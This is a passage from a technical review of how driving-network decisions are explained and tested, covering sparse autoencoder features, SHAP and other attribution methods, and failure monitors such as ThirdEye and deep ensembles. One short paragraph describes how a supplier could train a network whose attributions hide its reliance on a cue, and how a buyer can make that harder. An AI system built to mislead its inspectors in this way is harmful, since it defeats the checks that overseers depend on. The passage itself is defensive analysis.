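For example, if a feature has a strength of 1.0 in this scene and averages 0.2, and the gradient is 0.05, its estimated effect on the score is (1.0 − 0.2) × 0.05 = 0.04. The researchers then tested the features with the largest estimates by setting each one to its average, rerunning the scoring layers and measuring how much the score changed. They dropped the weak links to get a circuit, which is a map of the features that drive each output.

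Motzkus and Bernhard drew this map for a group of features that respond to a car ahead. As expected, these features affected the scores for progress and collisions. Their effect on the collision scores was much larger on paths that would have hit the car ahead. But one of them, feature 58, also affected the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to the training data, where a car close ahead often means there is a junction or traffic light.

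This looks like the red-light problem described at the start, where a network may respond to the car in front instead of the light. The experiment shows that the traffic-light head responds to feature 58, but it is less certain that feature 58 represents only a car ahead. The researchers computed the circuit from the ten scenes that activated each feature most. If many of those scenes included red lights, the feature may respond partly to the light itself, in which case its influence would be harmless.

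To decide between these explanations, a tester could stage a red light with no car ahead, and a car ahead at a green light. NAVSIM doesn't seem to separate the two cues often, since GTRS scored 0.9987 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights. The head's design makes the question harder to study because it gives its highest score when nothing is wrong, including when there is no traffic light. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend that future networks predict violations instead, so that a high value would point to something in the scene.

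A feature can also be active without supporting the chosen path. In one scene, feature 162, which responds to yellow markings at left turns, was strongly active while GTRS planned to go straight. The feature detected a possible left turn and lowered the score for going straight.

### Switching off three features

For the suppression experiment, Motzkus and Bernhard picked feature 177 because it lowered several parts of the predicted score. They added features 59 and 71, which were closely correlated with it and also influenced several heads. They set all three to zero in every scene and measured the driving again, using NAVSIM's own scoring and not the network's predictions:

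| Measure | SAE inserted | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The fairest comparison is with the unmodified GTRS, which scored 0.524. Inserting the SAE lowered the score by 0.028, and switching off the features raised it by 0.096. The net improvement was 0.069, and it required no retraining of the network.

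The car also drove more cautiously and made less progress, but this has little effect on the score. A drop of 0.10 in progress can lower a scene's score by at most 0.03, whereas staying on the drivable area can raise it from zero. A change that only made the planner choose shorter paths might have produced much of the same gain.

Motzkus and Bernhard do not report what happens when they switch off three other features, so it is unclear how much these three differ from the rest. They also chose the three for their influence rather than their meaning. The experiment shows that a tester can improve a planner's score by editing its features, but it doesn't identify a learned error that the edit removed.

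They describe the result as better closed-loop behavior. According to *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, however, the planner gets no feedback while the simulator carries out the planned four-second path. For instance, a planner too cautious to merge would not have to respond to the traffic building up behind it.

### Clusters that match the route command

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a simpler planner to study. It combines the image from one front camera, four seconds of the car's past motion and the route command into a single list of 384 activations, then uses that list to generate and score 50 candidate paths. The researchers trained an SAE with 384 features and *k* = 24 on this list after each of the planner's four main blocks.

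They then linked features of the last SAE that tended to be active in the same scenes, which produced four clusters totaling 161 features. When they assigned each of 106,360 scenes to its most active cluster, the cluster matched the route command in 98.3% of scenes. The rate was 99.8% for "straight", 92.9% for "left" and 86.4% for "right".

The match is weak evidence that the planner understands the scene, because the route command is one of its inputs. A planner that copied the command into its activations and did not use the camera could produce the same clusters. Two of the clusters belonged to "straight" and differed in speed, but speed is also an input. Judging by the percentages, roughly 80 to 90% of the scenes were "straight", so always guessing "straight" would be right that often.

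Gagvani and colleagues checked how much the features depend on the image. They took 9,000 images and ran each one with all three route commands and two versions of the past motion, one standing still and one moving steadily at about 6 m/s. That made 54,000 runs, in which they could separate the effect of each input:

| Source of variation in the features | Share |
|---|---|
| Route command | 26.1% |
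| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Route command and past motion together | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image together with one or both of the others | 18.5% |

The image alone accounts for 14.3% of the variation in the features. Another 18.5% comes from the image's effect changing with the command or the motion. A red light, for example, might change the features more when the car is moving. So the planner uses the camera, but two thirds of the variation doesn't depend on the image. The shares would probably shift with other test conditions, since standing still and driving at 6 m/s are very different states.

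### Editing the image and pushing the features

To find features that respond to particular objects, Gagvani and colleagues edited the camera images and kept the other inputs the same. A vision-language model looked at 1,000 scenes and proposed suitable edits for 615 of them, which an image generator then made. The edits included 193 green lights turned red, 95 red lights turned green, 145 added pedestrians and 46 added stop signs. In one example, turning a traffic light red strongly changed a few features, and the planned path changed from driving on to a complete stop.

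The edits sometimes went wrong. In one image, the generator added a stop sign in an odd place and deleted parked cars. In another, it put the pedestrian on a sidewalk away from the car's path. The researchers also count as a failure of the method a case where a clear stop sign barely shortened the planned path. That case is worth a tester's closer look, because the planner may be at fault instead.

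Next they turned up single features and measured how hard the planner braked. If a feature becomes more active when a red light appears, turning it up should make the car brake. The predicted direction was right in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, and the correlation between a feature's response and its effect on braking was only 0.172. A tester can therefore learn little about how much the car will brake from most features that respond to a red light, stop sign or pedestrian.

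Some features had a much clearer effect. Turning up feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes where Gagvani and colleagues tried it. A tester would not have expected this from the feature's cluster, which is the one for fast, straight driving.

Using the features to correct the planner's scores reduced the average error of the chosen path by 3.44%, compared with 2.74% using the original activations and 2.86% using an encoder trained only for this task. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding a correction, not from the SAE. All of these were open-loop tests, so they don't show whether the car would have driven better.

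### How far to trust the names

Motzkus and Bernhard say that naming every feature is generally not feasible. Testers don't necessarily need a name for every feature, but wrong names are a problem, and the usual checks do not reliably catch them.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, which mixed common and rare features, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, a top-*k* SAE, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the common features. This is a serious weakness for driving, where the features a tester most needs, such as a child running into the road, are rare.

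They also trained SAEs on language models with part of each SAE fixed at random values. The best of these did about as well as normal SAEs at producing describable features (0.87 against 0.90) and at changing the model's output as intended (0.73 against 0.72). A plausible name and a successful edit are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Nobody has made this comparison on a driving network.

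The features an SAE finds also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same language model with the same data and changed only the random starting values. Only 30% of the features in one large SAE reappeared. SAEs with the top-*k* rule, which both driving studies used, were less stable than an older type. However, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that do reappear carry most of the information the model uses. A tester could train several SAEs and keep only the features that all of them find, though neither driving study reports doing this.

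If the tester already knows what to look for, a linear probe is usually the better tool. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a comparison on language models in which ordinary probes beat probes on SAE features, even when labels were scarce or partly wrong. The main reason to use SAEs is that they might reveal faults nobody thought to look for.

The link between cars ahead and the traffic-light score is such a case. It is useful even if "car ahead" isn't exactly the right name for feature 58, because the name is specific enough to suggest two scenes that would confirm or refute the fault. An SAE therefore helps testers decide what to test next, but a requirement that mentions feature 58 would be unsafe because the next SAE may not contain that feature.

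## How does SHAP divide a driving decision among its inputs?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) gives each input a share of the credit for an output. It adds the input to a scene, measures how much the output changes, and averages that change over every order in which the inputs could be added. The shares add up to the total change in the output, but they depend on what the tester puts in place of a missing input. SHAP can work with inputs that already have names, such as a traffic light or the car ahead, whereas the features a sparse autoencoder produces still need to be named.

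### Dividing 3 m/s² of braking

Suppose a network brakes at 3 m/s² as it approaches a red light behind another car. The tester edits the camera images to hide the car, the light or both, and runs the network on each version:

| What the network sees | Braking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 m/s² |
| Car only | 2 m/s² |
| Red light only | 3 m/s² |
| Both | 3 m/s² |

Hiding one input at a time gives a misleading answer. Without the car, the network still brakes at 3 m/s², so the car seems not to matter. Without the light, braking falls by only 1 m/s². Because the network brakes for either cue alone, these two tests leave 2 m/s² of the braking unexplained.

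SHAP starts from the empty scene and adds the cues one by one, in every possible order:

| Order | Car adds | Light adds |
|---|---|---|
| Car, then light | 2 | 1 |
| Light, then car | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1 | 2 |

The car therefore gets 1 m/s² and the light gets 2 m/s². Lloyd Shapley devised this rule in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its players. For any number of features, the formula is:

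*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *φᵢ* is the share of feature *i*, *n* is the number of features, and *S* is a set of other features already given to the network. |*S*| is the size of that set, and *v*(*S*) is the output when the network is given only those features. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*, and the second is how much adding *i* changes the output. The sum runs over every set *S*, including the empty one. With two features, the first bracket is always ½, which gives the averages in the table.

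Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and showed that only Shapley values combine three properties. The shares and the starting value add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the network changes so that the feature contributes more. They also asked 52 people to divide money among three men whose joint earnings depended only on their highest score. The braking example works the same way, because the stronger cue alone determines how hard the network brakes. In this puzzle and a similar one, people's answers matched SHAP much better than they matched two rival methods. These results make SHAP a sensible rule for sharing credit, but they don't show that it helps testers find faults.

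### One decision, two sets of shares

The tester has to replace the hidden light with something. Suppose the first images showed plain sky there, and the tester now uses a green light instead. A green light suggests that the car ahead will soon move off, so the network brakes at only 1 m/s² for the car alone. The other three results stay the same. The car's share is now (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5 and the light's is (3 + 2) ÷ 2 = 2.5.

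The network still brakes at 3 m/s² in the real scene. The shares differ because one calculation measures what a red light adds compared with no light, and the other measures what it adds compared with a green one.

The tester has to choose values to stand in for missing features, called the baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, without a baseline, no attribution method with a basic property called sensitivity can make its shares add up to the output.

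In Lundberg and Lee's definition, the tester keeps the visible features fixed and averages the network's output over the values that the missing features usually take alongside them. Because this is hard to compute, most tools either draw the missing values at random from the data, which assumes that features are independent, or insert averages, which also assumes that the network is linear. Neither assumption holds in driving, since red lights and braking cars often appear together and driving networks are not linear.

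### Choosing the features

Pixels make poor features because there are so many and each means little. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) divides the images from all of a car's cameras into small regions and searches for those that best explain the planned path. PixelSHAP, from *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025), treats each object in an image as one feature and takes less than a minute per image. It explains text answers, not paths, and its results depended on how it hid the objects.

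SHAP can't separate the effects of inputs that are grouped into one feature. If the car ahead and its brake lights form one feature, for example, a tester can't tell from SHAP which of them the network responded to.

Other inputs, such as the car's speed or the route command, can also be features. Hidden units can be features too, as can the sparse autoencoder features to which Motzkus and Bernhard assigned credit. Attribution to hidden units is gray-box testing, but a tester can compute SHAP for inputs without looking inside the network, just by running it on edited scenes.

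### Choosing the output

SHAP explains one number at a time. If a network outputs a path, the tester has to pick one number to explain, such as the planned speed after two seconds. An input's share may differ between the planned speed and the probability of "stop", even in the same scene.

The number being divided can also be a network's error. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, used Shapley values to measure how much each surrounding road user improved or worsened a network's prediction of another vehicle's path. One of their networks, QEANet, makes ten predictions, and the best was off by 1.05 meters on average. The error rose to 1.12 meters when they hid all the other road users and fell to 0.96 meters when they showed only those with helpful Shapley values, so the unhelpful ones had canceled much of the benefit.

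Part of that improvement comes from the method itself, because the researchers used the vehicle's real path to decide which road users were helpful. The effect also varied between networks. For MTR, a network trained on Waymo's data, hiding the unhelpful road users reduced the error only from 0.700 to 0.695 meters. An earlier study, *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021), had concluded from Shapley values that such networks hardly use information about other road users when trained on popular datasets.

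### Approximating the sum

An exact calculation needs one run for every combination of features, which is 1,024 runs for 10 objects and about a million for 20. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes the problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of features grows, so testers approximate the result.

The simplest approximation is to try a random sample of orders. Jost and colleagues did this, but still limited part of their analysis to scenes with at most 24 road users to save computing time.

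Kernel SHAP runs the network on a sample of combinations and fits a linear formula to the results, in which each feature is 1 if visible and 0 if hidden. The fitted coefficients are the shares. The regression gives each combination this weight:

weight = (*n* − 1) ÷ [(number of combinations of that size) × |*S*| × (*n* − |*S*|)]

With four objects, Kernel SHAP gives a combination of one or three objects a weight of 3 ÷ (4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25 and a combination of two a weight of 3 ÷ (6 × 2 × 2) = 0.125. Scenes that show or hide very few objects get the most weight because they isolate the effects of single objects. For similar accuracy, Kernel SHAP needs fewer runs than sampling the orders in which objects are added, but Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain a small image of a handwritten digit.

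Deep SHAP is much faster because it uses the network's internals, computing shares for each simple part of the network and combining them backward from the output to the inputs. However, it assumes that the features are independent and the network is roughly linear. Gradient versions average the gradients at points between the real input and many baselines. According to *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020), the result is often close to the Shapley values.

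### Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Grad-CAM produces a heatmap from the feature maps in one layer of an image network. Each feature map is a grid showing where a certain pattern appears. Grad-CAM multiplies each map by the average gradient of the output with respect to that map, then adds up the maps. This is fast but coarse. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) derives Grad-CAM from a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the network with a linear approximation. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) shows that Grad-CAM counts only the effects that features have on their own. In the braking example, the separate effects add up to 5 m/s², and the overlap between the cues reduces that total by 2 m/s². SHAP splits the reduction equally between the car and the light,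 but Grad-CAM omits such joint effects.

Plain gradients can miss an input's effect. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (2020) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off. Beyond that point the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for the rise. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from the baseline to the real input, typically at about 50 points, and multiplying the average by the change in the input. The shares add up to the total change in the output, as they do in SHAP, but the two methods can divide it differently. Suppose braking is the larger of 2 × car and 3 × light, and both cues increase together from 0 to 1. The light's term is larger all the way, so integrated gradients assigns all 3 m/s² to the light and none to the car. The two methods agree when the output is a sum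 of separate effects, one for each input.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the backward method that Motzkus and Bernhard used for their heatmaps, has an implicit baseline. Lundberg and Lee point out that it is equivalent to another method, DeepLIFT, with every unit's baseline set to zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation also needs suitable rules for each type of layer. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution*, found that the standard rules gave no reasonable results on their driving network, so they adapted a version from medical imaging.

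### Credit for "front car" and "left curb"

A heatmap shows where the important pixels are, but not what they represent. If a traffic light overlaps a building in the image, the tester can't tell which mattered. Shi and colleagues addressed this with a second network that builds street images from ellipses called blobs. The network learned 40 types of blob from unlabeled driving images, and each type tends to represent one kind of thing. The researchers named the blobs by checking which labeled objects changed when a blob changed, and added directions such as "front" and "left" by hand.

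The network they explained takes a camera image and chooses among going forward, braking, turning left and turning right. Their method traces the decision back through the image to the blobs, using a variant of integrated gradients. Integrated gradients usually follows a straight path that fades in the whole image at once, but this variant changes the least influential features first so that it does not break up objects along the way. In one scene, the method attributed most of the decision to the road, the left curb and the car in front.

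In a survey, 50 people ranked the heatmaps of several methods by how well they picked out the important objects, and the paper's method came first. But the important objects were chosen using a simpler gradient method, so the survey measured agreement with another attribution method, not with what the network used. A better check was to add red circles to the images, an intervention prompted by the attributions, which led to wrong decisions in 27.6% of the validation set. The blobs also limit the method, because the second network learned from only one dataset and may represent other roads badly.

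### Attribution at a hidden layer

The same group also developed a method that assigns credit at a hidden layer. Shi, Li and colleagues, in *Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions*, represent the scene by multiplying each activation in a layer by its gradient. This product is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, and estimates how much the activation contributes to the decision. The method has three steps:

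1. Find a baseline close to the real activations at which the network no longer favors its decision. For a network with three choices, the target score is 0.3, just below an even split.
2. Move from the baseline to the real activations in 100 steps, each chosen to bring the products closer to those of the real scene.
3. Add up the gradients along the way to get each unit's share. For an image network, enlarge the result into a heatmap.

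The researchers tested the method on two networks. One predicts lane changes on German highways from statistics about the car and its neighbors, and the other chooses one of four actions from a camera image. They removed features in order of credit and measured the network's score for its original decision. If the shares are right, removing the least credited features first should leave the score high, and removing the most credited first should make it drop.

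| Method | Lane changes, least credited first | Lane changes, most credited first | Camera, least credited first | Camera, most credited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' method | 0.889 | 0.134 | 0.835 | 0.136 |
| Same baseline, straight path | 0.808 | 0.171 | 0.762 | 0.166 |
| SAMP, another path method | 0.831 | 0.152 | 0.794 | 0.125 |
| PRCA, based on relevance propagation | 0.803 | 0.179 | 0.767 | 0.162 |
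| Sampled Shapley values | 0.716 | 0.192 | not tested | not tested |
| Guided Grad-CAM | not tested | not tested | 0.701 | 0.251 |

The new method was best on three of the four measures. Sampled Shapley values did worst on lane changes, perhaps partly because the researchers limited the number of samples to keep the run time short. A weakness of this comparison, and of all such tests, is that the scores depend on what replaces the removed features.

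Checking the shares by retraining the network avoids that problem. Across all lane-change predictions, SHAP gave the standard deviations in the input only 1.6% of the credit and the 75th percentiles 24.3%. When Shi and colleagues retrained the network without the standard deviations, its accuracy did not fall, but it fell significantly without the 75th percentiles. These results support SHAP's division of the credit, although a retrained network can learn to use other inputs in place of the missing ones.

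The method takes about 7 seconds per input for the lane-change network and 29 seconds for the camera network, so it suits analysis after a drive. The researchers also applied it to TransFuser, which outputs a series of points to drive through. They could only inspect the resulting heatmaps, because existing measures of accuracy require a single score.

### Unrealistic scenes and correlated cues

Any method that hides features runs the network on scenes unlike any in its training data. A gray rectangle over a traffic light may change the braking because the rectangle is unfamiliar, not because the light is gone.

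One way to make the altered inputs less unusual is to edit the images more realistically. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to remove single objects from 210 street scenes and fill the gaps with plausible background. They then measured how far each removal shifted the path planned by Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model. Removing a red light shifted the path by an average of 0.76 meters, compared with 0.23 meters for a green one. But they also blanked every camera except the front one, so the input as a whole was still unusual.

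Object importance was also unstable. When the researchers repeated the test with three random seeds, only 39.7% of top-three objects stayed in the top three. The model generates its paths partly at random, so small effects are easy to confuse with noise. Removing one object at a time also misses cues that can substitute for each other, as in the braking example. SHAP would detect such cues, but it would need many more edited images.

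Another reply is to fill in the hidden features only with values that usually accompany the visible ones, as the original definition of SHAP requires. This can give credit to inputs that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network brakes at 3 m/s² only when the brake lights ahead are on, and ignores the traffic light. In the recordings, red lights and brake lights always appear together, in a third of scenes, so the average braking is 1 m/s². If the tester shows only the red light, the filled-in scene includes brake lights, and the network brakes at 3 m/s². Showing only the brake lights gives the same result. SHAP therefore credits each cue with 1 m/s², half of the braking above average. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier works that found this problem.

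If the tester instead combines the red light with cars from random scenes, SHAP correctly gives the light no credit. The resulting combinations, such as a car braking at a green light, are rare in the recordings, but they separate the effects of the two cues. Test images should therefore look real, but they don't need to show typical combinations of objects.

Correlated cues cause another problem when engineers retrain a network. If two cues nearly always appear together, the network may rely on one after the first training run and the other after the next, with similar accuracy. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that a ranking of such features cannot simultaneously reflect the individual network, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

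Driving networks show similar instability. Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times with different random seeds, and the five versions agreed on which road users were helpful little more often than expected by chance. Within a single version, the Shapley values were mostly consistent.

Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the shares over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The average is useful for learning which cues the data supports, but less useful for approving a car, because the tester needs to know which cue that car's network learned. SHAP shares can differ between versions because the networks themselves differ, so a tester should repeat the analysis after each retraining.

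### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Testers often want to know what would happen if the scene changed slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP and integrated gradients can't reliably predict this. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function.

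Suppose a network's only input is the distance to a red light. It brakes at 2 m/s² when the light is 30 meters away, and its average braking over the baseline distances is also 2 m/s². Completeness then gives distance a share of 2 − 2 = 0, whether braking rises steeply, falls or stays constant around 30 meters. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for models as flexible as neural networks, any share can occur with any behavior near the scene. In the worst case, a tester who sees only the shares can do no better than guess at that behavior.

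Real networks might not match the worst case, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether a feature's share predicted which way the output would move when the feature increased, and whether the output would react to small changes in the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on almost all the datasets. Simpler gradient methods did better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. None of the datasets came from driving, and the image tests used single pixels as features, so the results are weaker evidence about shares for whole objects.

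They recommend testing the question directly instead. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases where a network reacts to small changes in any of ten features, without false alarms, if the output can't change too abruptly. A tester with a simulator often needs far fewer runs and can move the light from 60 meters to 20 in small steps, recording the braking.

The theorem also means that a supplier could in principle manipulate an explanation. Because the shares depend on the baseline, the supplier could train a network that drives normally but responds to gray rectangles in a way that hides its reliance on some cue. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that networks with misleading shares exist, but they don't show that anyone has built one for a car. A carmaker checking a supplier's network can make manipulation harder by keeping its baseline secret and using edited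 scenes that look real.

### Two networks with the same shares

In the first braking example, the light's share of 2 m/s² means that replacing plain sky with the red light increased braking by 2 m/s² on average over both orders. Hiding the light reduced braking by only 1 m/s², so the share doesn't measure the effect of hiding it. A network can also use an input whose share is zero, because increases in some combinations can cancel decreases in others.

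The shares also don't reveal whether the network would stop for the light alone. Compare the first network with another that brakes equally hard when it sees both cues:

| What the network sees | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| Car only | 2 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| Red light only | 3 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Both | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Share of the car | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
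| Share of the light | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |

When braking from 50 km/h for the light alone, the first network stops the car in about 32 meters. The second would need about 96 meters, so it would run a red light 60 meters away. Both networks have the same SHAP shares, but the runs used to calculate them reveal the fault, so a tester should always report those runs too.

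## Has feature attribution found faults in driving networks?

Feature attribution has helped testers find roads on which a driving network fails and sort failing images by cause. But later studies found that methods without attribution were better at predicting and sorting failures. The clearest case of engineers finding faults and then reducing them by retraining mainly involves networks that monitor the driver rather than drive the car.

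### Warnings from a changing heatmap

A heatmap shows which pixels affect the steering. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the heatmap changes before a car leaves the road. In one example, the heatmap highlights the edges of the lane during normal driving, but a few seconds before the car runs off the road, much of the highlighting has moved to the background. The paper calls these heatmaps attention maps, but they come from gradients and are unrelated to the attention layers in language models.

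Their tool, ThirdEye, turns the maps into warnings in four steps:

1. It makes 20 copies of each camera image with random noise, computes the gradient of the steering angle with respect to every pixel, and averages the results. This method, SmoothGrad, gives a less speckled map than a single gradient.
2. It reduces each map to one number, which can be the average brightness, the average change since the previous map, or the error that a second network makes when it tries to reproduce the map. The second network has seen only maps from normal driving.
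3. It takes the highest or the average number in each window of about one second.
4. It fits a statistical distribution to the numbers from normal driving and sets the alarm threshold so that about 5% of normal windows exceed it.

The tool therefore needs no examples of failures. The printed formula for the second step averages the signed changes, so increases and decreases can cancel out. If four pixels change from 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.0 to 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the highlight has moved from the first two to the last two, but the average change is zero. Averaging the sizes of the changes gives 0.5.

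Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye on the steering network DAVE-2 in the Udacity driving simulator, where the car drove laps at a constant 30 mph. In 51 laps, the car drove through rain, snow, fog or darkness, although the network was trained only on sunny images. Another 20 laps were sunny, but the networks had planted faults such as mislabeled training data or a badly chosen learning rate. The car left the track 349 times, and the planted faults caused about two thirds of these failures.

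The best version, which used the change between maps, predicted 98% of the failures three seconds ahead, when the car was about 40 meters from leaving the track. The researchers also tested SelfOracle, a black-box monitor from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), which predicted 75% of the failures three seconds ahead. SelfOracle measures how well an autoencoder trained on sunny images reproduces the camera image, without using the driving network.

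The gap between ThirdEye and SelfOracle was widest for the networks with planted faults, where ThirdEye predicted every failure three seconds ahead and SelfOracle predicted 54%. In those laps, the camera image looks normal until the car is leaving the road. The best argument for looking inside the network is that a monitor using only the image has little evidence of such a failure beforehand.

ThirdEye's weakness was false alarms. Only 44% of its warnings were correct, and the 5% setting allows about three false alarms per minute of normal driving. The paper's main score, F3, understates this problem because it gives far more weight to catching failures than to avoiding false alarms. A monitor that catches every failure scores 81% even if only 30% of its warnings are correct.

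Stocco and colleagues are also unclear about where the false alarms occurred. They write that the false alarms came from sunny laps driven by the sound network, but also that they measured precision in abnormal conditions. If the first statement is right, an alarm that stayed on throughout a faulty network's lap would get a perfect score. They suggest that the faulty networks are uncertain all the time, which would explain why the warnings were as reliable three seconds ahead as one second ahead. A tester can use such an alarm to identify a faulty network, but not to predict when it will fail.

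### Cheaper monitors did better

Two of ThirdEye's developers later compared it with a simpler monitor, called a deep ensemble, in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024). The ensemble consists of many copies of DAVE-2 trained from different random starting values, and it gives a warning when the copies disagree about the steering angle. *DeepXplore* similarly used disagreement between networks to find wrong steering angles.

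They tested the monitors on 265 failures from the same simulator. The table shows averages over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead:

| Monitor | Correct warnings | Failures caught | F3, all tests | F3, extreme weather or darkness | F3, planted faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66% | 66% | 84% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% | 92% | 57% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 90% | 87% | 93% |
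| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 94% | 100% | 93% |

SelfOracle did better than ThirdEye overall, reversing the earlier result. Part of the reversal probably comes from the settings, because Grewal and colleagues gave each monitor its best alarm threshold and matched the time windows to each recording's actual frame rate. ThirdEye still did much better than SelfOracle on planted faults, so its heatmaps seem to contain information about the network that the camera image lacks.

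Both ensembles had better overall scores than ThirdEye and SelfOracle. The small ensemble, with five networks, was also the fastest monitor in the table, at 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle and 17.7 for the ensemble of 50. ThirdEye was by far the slowest because it had to compute a heatmap for every frame. The ensemble's result on planted faults should be read with some care, because the researchers appear to have replayed images from the faulty networks' drives to newly trained, sound networks. If so, the ensemble detected that the car had reached an unusual position without examining the network that had put it there.

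Probes of hidden layers have had the same problem. Liang and colleagues, for example, did not compare their linear probes with a probe on the raw input. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, made a similar comparison for VAD, one of the same driving models. Advani counted a planned path as a failure if it strayed too far from the recorded one. A probe on the planning activations reached a ranking score of 0.868, but a monitor using only the car's state, the route command and the planned path reached 0.924. A tester who wants warnings of failures should therefore try the visible signals first, and add internal ones only if they improve the result.

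### Making a road harder where the heatmap changes

False alarms do less harm when a simulator can check every suspicion. Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *XMutant*, used heatmaps to decide how to change a test, and let the simulator determine whether the new test made the network fail. For driving, each test is a two-lane road whose centerline follows a curve through 12 control points. Their tool, XMutant, starts with a road that DAVE-2 can drive and repeats these steps:

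1. The car drives the road while the tool computes a heatmap for every frame.
2. For each section of the road, the tool averages the size of the changes between consecutive heatmaps.
3. It picks a control point at random, favoring sections where the heatmap changed most.
4. It moves that point sideways by half the width of the road, and the car drives the new road.

The search stops when the car leaves the road or after 30 rounds. The baseline, a tool called DeepJanus, changes the road in the same way but picks both the point and the direction at random. On 55 starting roads, XMutant worked best with Grad-CAM++, a refined version of Grad-CAM:

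| Rounds | Random point and direction | Heatmap picks the point, random direction | Heatmap also picks the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 49% | 36% |
| 10 | 51% | 75% | 75% |
| 15 | 65% | 85% | 95% |
| 20 | 75% | 95% | 95% |
| 30 | 84% | 95% | 95% |

Each number is the share of roads on which the search had found a failure. For the last column, the tool moved the point toward the side of the image where the heatmap was brighter.

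The paper reports that XMutant produces "up to 125% more" inputs that cause failures, but that figure comes from a network that reads handwritten digits. For driving, the reported gain is 27%, which matches the difference after 20 rounds. After 30 rounds, the difference had shrunk to 13%, or 52 roads against 46. The main benefit is therefore speed, which is useful because each round requires a simulated drive. The best versions made the car fail on 95% of the roads within 15 to 20 rounds, and the random search never reached that share.

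Using the heatmap to choose where to change the road helped in the driving tests, but using it to choose the direction of the change brought no significant gain. Choosing the direction this way made a large difference with digits. After 200 changes, the tool had made the network misread 74% of the digits when it moved points on their outlines toward the brightest area of the heatmap, compared with 21% when it moved them in random directions and 15% for DeepJanus. Chen, Biagiola and colleagues suggest that a single change has a less predictable effect in closed-loop driving, where errors build up and repeated runs can differ.

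The comparison also does not include the simple alternative of choosing the section where the steering angle varies most. This might work as well as XMutant, because a heatmap may change most where the car steers erratically, and it would not require a heatmap or access to the network.

A test generator must also produce tests that the network should pass. The paper's validity figure, above 89%, is based on ChatGPT's judgments of whether movie reviews were meaningful. For the digits, ten people found about 90% of the altered images readable, but only about 70% still looked like the original digit. For the rest, the network's changed answer may have been correct.

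Nobody judged the roads, and the tool checked only that each one had different start and end points, fitted into a square of fixed size and did not cross itself. None of these rules limits how sharp a bend can be, so some of the failures may have happened on roads that no car could follow at that speed. The failures on drivable roads are real closed-loop failures, but they only show where DAVE-2 leaves the lane and don't identify which cue caused the error.

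### Sorting failures by their heatmaps

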